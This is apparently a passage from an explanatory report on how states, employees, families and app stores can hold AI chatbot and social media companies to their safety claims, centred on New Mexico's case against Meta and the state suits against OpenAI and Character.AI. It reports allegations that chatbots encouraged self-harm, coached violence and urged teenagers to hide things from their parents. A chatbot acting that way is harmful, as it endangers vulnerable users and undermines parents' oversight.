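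*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that AI companies promise not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts for testing that follows published rules. People seeking dangerous instructions might call themselves researchers, so the company can require testers to report faults privately first and to avoid other users' data. It shouldn't require testers to register their accounts with it, because it could then treat those accounts more carefully than others. A university could instead keep the list of accounts and vouch for a tester whose account the company suspends.

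### Employees

Employees can correct a company in ways no outsider can, as the disclosures from Meta showed, but the newest AI whistleblower law mostly covers other dangers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects only employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents at companies that build the most advanced models. They can report a specific and substantial danger arising from a "catastrophic risk", or a breach of SB 53 itself. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident involving one of a few listed dangers, such as help with biological weapons.

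Ordinary consumer harm falls outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. If a chatbot encourages self-harm in 100 separate conversations a month, those conversations don't count as a single incident with 50 victims, and self-harm advice isn't one of the listed dangers. The law's restrictions on false statements about catastrophic risk therefore don't cover a false claim that a chatbot is "safe for teens."

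An older California law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, is more useful here. It protects employees in any industry who tell a government agency or a superior about what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law. An engineer who knew that the invented company had made up its failure rate could report this to the attorney general as false advertising. The section doesn't generally protect someone who goes to a journalist or who reports something harmful but legal. Once the main rules of Adam's Law take effect, more of what could go wrong with a companion chatbot will be illegal, so the section will cover more reports.

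The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley and a bipartisan group introduced in May 2025, is broader than SB 53. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a violation of federal law connected with AI, or a company's failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Deceptive advertising violates the FTC Act, so an employee who reported a false safety claim would probably qualify. It is less certain that teenagers' growing dependence on a chatbot would count as a danger to public health. The bill would also stop companies from using employment contracts to make staff give up these rights.

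## When the claim proves false

The invented company withdrew its claim when the July test failed. If a company keeps advertising a false claim, the challenge is most likely to come from a state attorney general. Every US state has a law against deceptive business practices, usually modelled on the one the FTC enforces. An attorney general can demand documents, ask a court to stop the practice and seek a penalty for each violation.

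Like the FTC, a state usually has to prove only that a statement or omission was likely to mislead consumers about something that mattered to them. Some states also require proof of what the company knew. Under New Mexico's Unfair Practices Act, the company must have made the misleading statement knowingly, and a wilful violation can cost it up to $5,000. For the invented chatbot, the saved advertisement and the failed test would show that the claim was false, and the company's dated log would help show when the company found out.

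### How a New Mexico jury counted to 75,000

New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023, after state agents posing as children opened accounts and documented the sexual solicitations they received. According to the New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026), the state based the suit on Meta's own statements and design choices because federal law protects platforms from liability for what users post.

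On March 24, 2026, after a trial of nearly seven weeks, a jury found that Meta had made false or misleading statements and engaged in "unconscionable" practices, which took unfair advantage of children's inexperience. Jurors weighed specific statements about safety by Mark Zuckerberg, Adam Mosseri and Antigone Davis, Meta's global head of safety. They also had a checklist of things Meta had allegedly failed to disclose (Lee, 2026, *Jury finds Meta's platforms are harmful to children*).

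The next table pairs some of the state's allegations with evidence from the trial. The evidence comes from the *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), which the judge in New Mexico's First Judicial District Court issued after a second phase of the case.

| What Meta allegedly misrepresented or left out | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Whether its platforms were safe for children | A 2019 internal document said that 26% of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers" were teenagers |
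| What its algorithms promoted | An employee wrote in 2020 that a feature suggesting new contacts was responsible for 80% of rule-breaking connections between adults and minors |
| The risk of compulsive use | A 2018 internal report called features such as autoplay "addictive-like", and a 2022 presentation said 18.3% of teenagers on Instagram showed behaviour associated with problematic use |
| How much content about suicide teenagers saw | An expert testified that Meta's published figures reflect what Meta can detect, not what teenagers experience |

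Meta's lawyers told the jury that the company discloses risks and works to remove harmful material, though some gets through.

Jurors counted people, so the size of the penalty doesn't show which executive's statements they thought were false. The judge told them to decide how many under-18s in New Mexico had used the platform because they weren't properly informed of the risks, or wouldn't have used it if they had been. KANW's *Santa Fe jury awards New Mexico $375M in Meta child exploitation case* (2026) reported that the jury settled on 37,500 users for each of the two kinds of violation, or 75,000 violations in total. At $5,000 each, the penalty was $375 million.

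The state had asked for more than $2 billion, based on 207,800 monthly teenage users. A juror said the jury's lower number, 37,500, was its estimate of how many teenagers may have been affected, according to Quartz. That estimate can only have been rough, since nobody knows how many teenagers would have avoided Instagram after reading a warning. KANW described 37,500 as a quarter of New Mexico's teenagers, which implies that New Mexico has about 150,000, well below the 207,800 users the state counted. Some teenagers presumably had several accounts, and the state's method would have charged Meta for each one.

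The choice of unit would matter just as much for a chatbot. In a typical month, 40,000 teenagers talk to the invented chatbot about self-harm, and 100 of them get a reply that encourages or assists it. At $5,000 per teenager, the penalty would be $500,000 if the court counted only those 100, and $200 million if it counted all 40,000 who relied on the false claim.

### What the judge would and wouldn't order

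In the second phase, the state argued that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right the public shares. It asked for $3.7 billion (Salvatore, 2026, *Meta Owes $3.7B For 'Public Nuisance,' NM AG Tells Judge*). On August 6, 2026, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million towards treatment, screening and similar work over five years. Including the jury's penalty, Meta owed $942 million.

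Meta had pointed to the prevalence figures it publishes, but the judge found that they neither disclosed the risks to young people nor corrected Meta's misleading statements. Meta didn't show people a link to the figures when they signed up, and finding them in the app took several steps. A company therefore can't count on accurate statistics in a hard-to-find report to make up for misleading public assurances.

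The judge also rejected some of the state's demands as too vague. He called its requests about algorithms "vague and aspirational, rather than objective and measurable", and thought they probably also conflicted with federal law and the First Amendment. He refused to appoint a child-safety monitor because the state hadn't made clear what the monitor would measure or what would count as compliance. He compared this to letting a factory's pollution inspector choose the pollutants, set the limits and then redesign the product.

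He tried to write requirements that either side could check. Under-18s may use Facebook and Instagram for no more than 90 hours a month in total, and a person must review every report of child sexual exploitation within 48 hours. The requirement that Meta improve its rate of detecting new child sexual abuse images by at least 5% in five years is less objective than it looks. Nobody knows how many images Meta misses, Meta reports its own starting rate, and the order doesn't specify whether 5% means percentage points.

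The order also requires Meta to "prohibit and prevent" under-18s in New Mexico from having romantic or sexualised exchanges with its AI characters and assistant. This wording allows no failures, so one such conversation on a teenager's account could show a breach. The judge described Meta's "exasperated surprise" that teenagers didn't use its chatbots as instructed, and replied that companies should expect mischievous and malicious use. His reply weakens the defence that a tester goaded the chatbot.

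Meta has to file a public progress report every six months. However, PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* noted that the order sets no deadline for the new features and applies only in New Mexico, and that Meta planned to appeal. If Meta posts a bond, the five-year period pauses during the appeal.

### The settlement with 47 states

Most other states had sued Meta in federal court or in their own courts. A federal jury trial covering the claims of California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey began in Oakland on August 18, 2026, and Meta settled eight days later. It denied the allegations and admitted nothing, so the settlement does not establish that any of its statements were false.

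Reports gave different totals for Meta's settlement with the states. *Meta reaches landmark $18 billion settlement with states* (Ortutay, Chan and Huamani, 2026) used Meta's figure of $18 billion. *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General, 2026) said up to $17 billion, and *AG Jennings announces largest Big Tech settlement in history* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2026) gave $12.1 billion. *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (PPC Land, 2026) added up the payment schedules in the agreement.

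| Payment | Amount |
|---|---|
| Guaranteed instalments over ten years | $11.66 billion |
| Settlement of older claims about Facebook users' data | $0.46 billion |
| States' legal costs | $0.075 billion |
| Guaranteed total | $12.19 billion |
| Extra instalments if Meta's rivals accept similar terms | $5.02 billion |
| Maximum | $17.21 billion |

The guaranteed instalments come to about $1.17 billion a year, less than Meta earned from two days of advertising in the second quarter of 2026.

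Counts of the participating attorneys general also differed. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Announces Historic Settlement with Meta Platforms Inc* (2026) counted 51, from 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Meta counted 52 because it included Texas, which PPC Land found only on the agreement's list of states that could still join. New Mexico and Florida weren't among the 47 states either.

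Many of the terms are specific enough for an outsider to check, at least after the main product changes fall due in late February 2027.

| What Meta agreed to | How to check it | Main exception or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Lock teenagers out after two hours a day unless a parent agrees to more | A test account and a clock | Messaging and videos of 22 minutes or longer don't count |
| Lock them out from midnight to 6 a.m. unless a parent lifts the block | The same account | Messaging stays open |
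| Mute notifications from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. | Leave the account idle overnight | Urgent security notices |
| Decide 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours | Meta's records, or a batch of test reports | Meta must have processes "designed" to achieve this, which is weaker than promising the result |
| Mistake no more than 3% of 13- to 15-year-olds and 10% of 16- and 17-year-olds for adults | Yearly tests by an accredited laboratory | Looser limits if Meta uses its own technology |
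| Make no misleading statements about how well its teenage safety features work | Compare each statement with the evidence | The auditor doesn't cover it |

The limits on age errors are the most useful precedent for chatbots because they set the kind of threshold that OpenAI's help page lacks. In the earlier example of a chatbot with a million users, missing 3% of minors instead of 10% would cut the failure rate on self-harm for minors from 0.59% to about 0.25%.

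An independent auditor will monitor most of the terms. Meta and a committee of up to six attorneys general choose the auditor together, and Meta pays. The auditor can see raw data and internal messages and can take concerns directly to the states. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must write a plan to fix it and get the auditor's approval. This arrangement is much stronger than the audit clause in Adam's Law, under which the company picks the auditor and the state sees the full report only for cause.

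The auditor publishes a summary of each yearly report, and the first is more than a year away. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit for people who work on platform safety, said the states will apparently have to keep the full reports confidential, so the public is unlikely to see the data (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*). The auditor's other recommendations don't bind Meta.

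The settlement's ban on misleading statements is the term that matters most for safety claims and one of the hardest to enforce. According to PPC Land, the ban covers only statements made after the settlement took effect. A majority of the states' committee must agree to act, and they must first give Meta 30 days' notice and a chance to propose a correction. A misleading advertising campaign could be over by then. Meta can also comply by saying nothing about how well its safety features work.

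Some of the settlement's terms depend on Meta's competitors. If Snap, TikTok and YouTube all accept equivalent rules, the time limit tightens to one hour per app and two hours across Meta's apps, and the night block runs from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. Meta pays the extra $5 billion only if its most profitable rivals also owe the states comparable sums. Calvert (2026), in *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, names only Google and TikTok as the relevant rivals, perhaps because the payment condition applies to companies with annual profits above $10 billion, which excludes Snap.

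Critics disagree about whether the deal is too weak or too strong. Arturo Béjar, who had testified at the trial, warned parents not to treat it as an "all clear". Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, pointed out that it leaves infinite scroll in place. Calvert reports the opposite complaint, that some of the changes would violate the First Amendment if a legislature imposed them. Meta's consent avoids that problem, which may be the best argument for settling. The New Mexico judge had refused to order changes to Meta's recommendation algorithms, but the settlement gives teenagers the option of a chronological feed.

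### The suits against chatbot companies

State attorneys general have begun using the same laws against chatbot companies. Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026, alleging that the company had put profit ahead of children's safety and that its chatbots had encouraged self-harm and exposed minors to sexual content. Pennsylvania sued in May over the chatbot that allegedly posed as a licensed professional. Florida sued OpenAI in June.

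On October 14, 2026, eight states filed separate suits against OpenAI: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Texas followed. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) describes some of the allegations, which readers can compare with what OpenAI says about its product.

| What OpenAI says | What the states allege |
|---|---|
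| The teenage version has safeguards designed to reduce exposure to self-harm and violence | ChatGPT has coached people to kill themselves or hurt others (Iowa) |
| Under-18s need a parent's permission to use ChatGPT | ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from telling parents, friends or the authorities what they have told it (Arizona) |
| Outside experts review its policies and the model's behaviour | ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice and encourages paranoia (Iowa) |

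Even if every allegation is true, the two columns don't flatly contradict each other, because OpenAI promised so little. To prove deception, the states will have to show that parents reasonably took such statements to mean more, or that OpenAI knew its safeguards worked badly and didn't disclose it. Internal test results would help the states far more than a collection of terrible conversations.

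OpenAI answered that it had already built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. It also wanted states to work on policies for the whole industry rather than for one company. It said again that teenagers average under 15 minutes of use a day, but a dangerous conversation can take less time than that. As of early December 2026, no court in these state suits appears to have decided whether a chatbot company's safety claims were false.

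Character.AI may not be able to pay even if it loses, because its parent company, Character Technologies, is in bankruptcy. Forty attorneys general filed a notice in the bankruptcy case on October 14, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (2026). They said the company's chatbots had encouraged children to use illegal drugs, commit crimes and hide things from their parents, and asked the court to protect children and consumers in any sale.

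Bankruptcy normally pauses lawsuits against a company, but states can still enforce their consumer-protection laws. A court can order the company to stop a practice or set a penalty, though the state then has to wait alongside other creditors to collect it. A buyer could also acquire the bankrupt company's characters and its records of children's chats without taking on its promises, unless the bankruptcy court makes those promises a condition of the sale.

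### The companies' defences

A company will probably argue first that its assurance was puffery. New Mexico's verdict suggests that this defence is risky when internal documents contradict the assurance, because jurors can compare what executives told the public with what employees told those executives.

Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from liability for users' posts, has so far done little to help Meta in these state cases. The New Mexico judge held that it didn't apply because the state was suing over Meta's features, not its users' content. Massachusetts's highest court reached a similar conclusion about design claims in April 2026. The defence looks even weaker for a chatbot, which composes its own replies. A company could argue that the replies only rearrange what other people wrote. Appeal courts have yet to settle that question, but a company's advertisements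 are its own speech either way.

The First Amendment doesn't protect false advertising, but it may limit what a court can do about the product, which is why the New Mexico judge did not order changes to autoplay and infinite scroll. Whether a chatbot's replies count as protected speech is unresolved. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to hold, at an early stage, that Character.AI's output was speech. The case concerned a 14-year-old boy who had killed himself after long conversations with one of the company's characters. Character.AI settled with his mother in January 2026, so no appeal court reviewed the ruling.

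Causation was the hardest issue in New Mexico. An expert for the state estimated that one in ten children aged 11 to 17 had a mental-health concern that they wouldn't have had without social media. Meta's experts replied that studies don't definitively establish that social media causes such harm. The judge preferred the state's evidence, taken as a whole. The estimate came largely from a 2023 survey of students, adjusted for other factors the survey had recorded. A survey like that can't fully rule out that unhappy teenagers simply spend more time online. It also measured the effect of all social media, though the judge reduced the fund to reflect Meta's share of the market.

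That dispute mattered much more to the nuisance claim than to the deception claim. A state can show that an assurance was misleading without establishing why anyone became depressed, but a family seeking compensation has to link the product to their child's injury. When Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI, the company responded that he had misused ChatGPT and that it had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. A specific commitment avoids most of this argument, because 3,000 test conversations can show that the chatbot broke it, whether or not anyone can establish what harmed a particular teenager.

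### Whether companies will just say less

If companies are penalized for false claims, their lawyers will tell them to make fewer claims of any kind. The invented company could delete "safe for teens" and publish no failure rate, leaving a state with nothing to disprove. A competitor that had published an honest failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would then face more legal risk than a company that had never tested its chatbot.

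Staying silent didn't protect Meta, because part of New Mexico's case was about what the company had failed to disclose. But the state relied heavily on Meta's own research to show what the company knew, so another company could conclude that it is safer not to do the research. Courts could reduce this incentive by being more lenient with a company that measures a problem, publishes the result and promptly withdraws the claim, as the invented company did in July.

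States can also require companies to make some statements. Adam's Law requires a company to publish a child safety policy. An attorney general can then compare the policy with what the company does and sue if it is false. But the company can still fill the policy with phrases like "appropriate safeguards", which are too vague to check.

The First Amendment limits what a state can make companies report. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court that covers California considered a state law requiring large social media platforms to report how they defined and dealt with categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. The court held that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it made companies state opinions on politically contested questions. California settled in February 2025 and agreed not to enforce the requirement, but platforms still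 had to publish their terms of service.

States have more freedom to require factual, uncontroversial information about a company's own product. A rule that made companies publish the number of test conversations, the number of failures and the date would probably hold up fairly well in court. A rule that made them explain what counts as "emotional dependence" would be easier to challenge, especially since the same court objected in *NetChoice v. Bonta* to making companies assess which content might harm children. A rule on reporting self-harm failures falls in between, because the count is a fact but depends on scoring rules that reasonable people dispute. The state could let each company choose its own scoring rules as long as it published them, though the results would then be harder to compare.

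New Mexico's order tests how much a court can require. Meta must show teenagers a banner at least once a week that links to its safety information, and the state can edit the banner before approving it. The judge said he wanted a straightforward presentation of the risks, neither frightening nor promotional. Meta may well argue on appeal that the order lets the state write the company's speech.

The size of the penalty also affects the incentive. Adam's Law sets its penalties per child, so a teenager with several accounts is counted only once, but it leaves open which children to count. If the penalty were $1,000 per child, the invented company would owe $100,000 for a month in which 100 children got a harmful reply, and $40 million for a missing default setting that affected all 40,000. Companies would therefore have a stronger reason to get the simple features right than to reduce rare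 failures in conversations.

### Families, investors and app stores

Attorneys general aren't the only people who can make a company pay for a false claim, though the others mostly have narrower aims.

| Who acts | What they usually have to show | What they can get | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| State attorney general | A statement or omission likely to mislead consumers | Penalties and court orders covering the whole state | Slow, and limited by staff and politics |
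| Family | That the product or the claim injured a particular person | Compensation | Causation, and confidential settlements |
| Investors | A misstatement that mattered to the value of their shares, or a failure by the board | Money for shareholders or the company | Aimed at financial loss, not at children |
| App store | A breach of the store's rules | A higher age rating, or removal of the app | The store decides, and the website stays open |

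Private suits can produce a verdict about one person's experience. On March 25, 2026, the day after New Mexico's verdict, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million in total. Meta's settlement with the states does not affect such individual claims or those of school districts. California's 2025 chatbot law lets people injured by a violation sue for the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation. The $1,000 minimum is too little to interest most lawyers in a minor breach but could add up if many families sued.

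A false safety claim can be challenged for misleading investors when the truth would hurt the share price. Haugen's complaints to the Securities and Exchange Commission took this route, and in November 2025 Meta settled for $190 million with shareholders who blamed its board for failures linked to the Cambridge Analytica scandal. The money in such cases goes to shareholders or back to the company. This route is also less useful against a chatbot company whose shares don't trade publicly, because it has fewer investors to mislead and publishes less for them to check.

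App stores can act fastest, since Apple and Google don't need a court's permission to change a rating or remove an app. Character.AI's app was rated 12+ in Apple's store until 2024, when the rating rose to 17+. But developers largely rate their own apps by answering a questionnaire, and a store that removes a popular app loses revenue. At little cost, Apple and Google could require any developer who wants a 13+ rating for a chatbot to submit a dated test report with the failure rate and the number of conversations, and they could show both figures beside the age rating.
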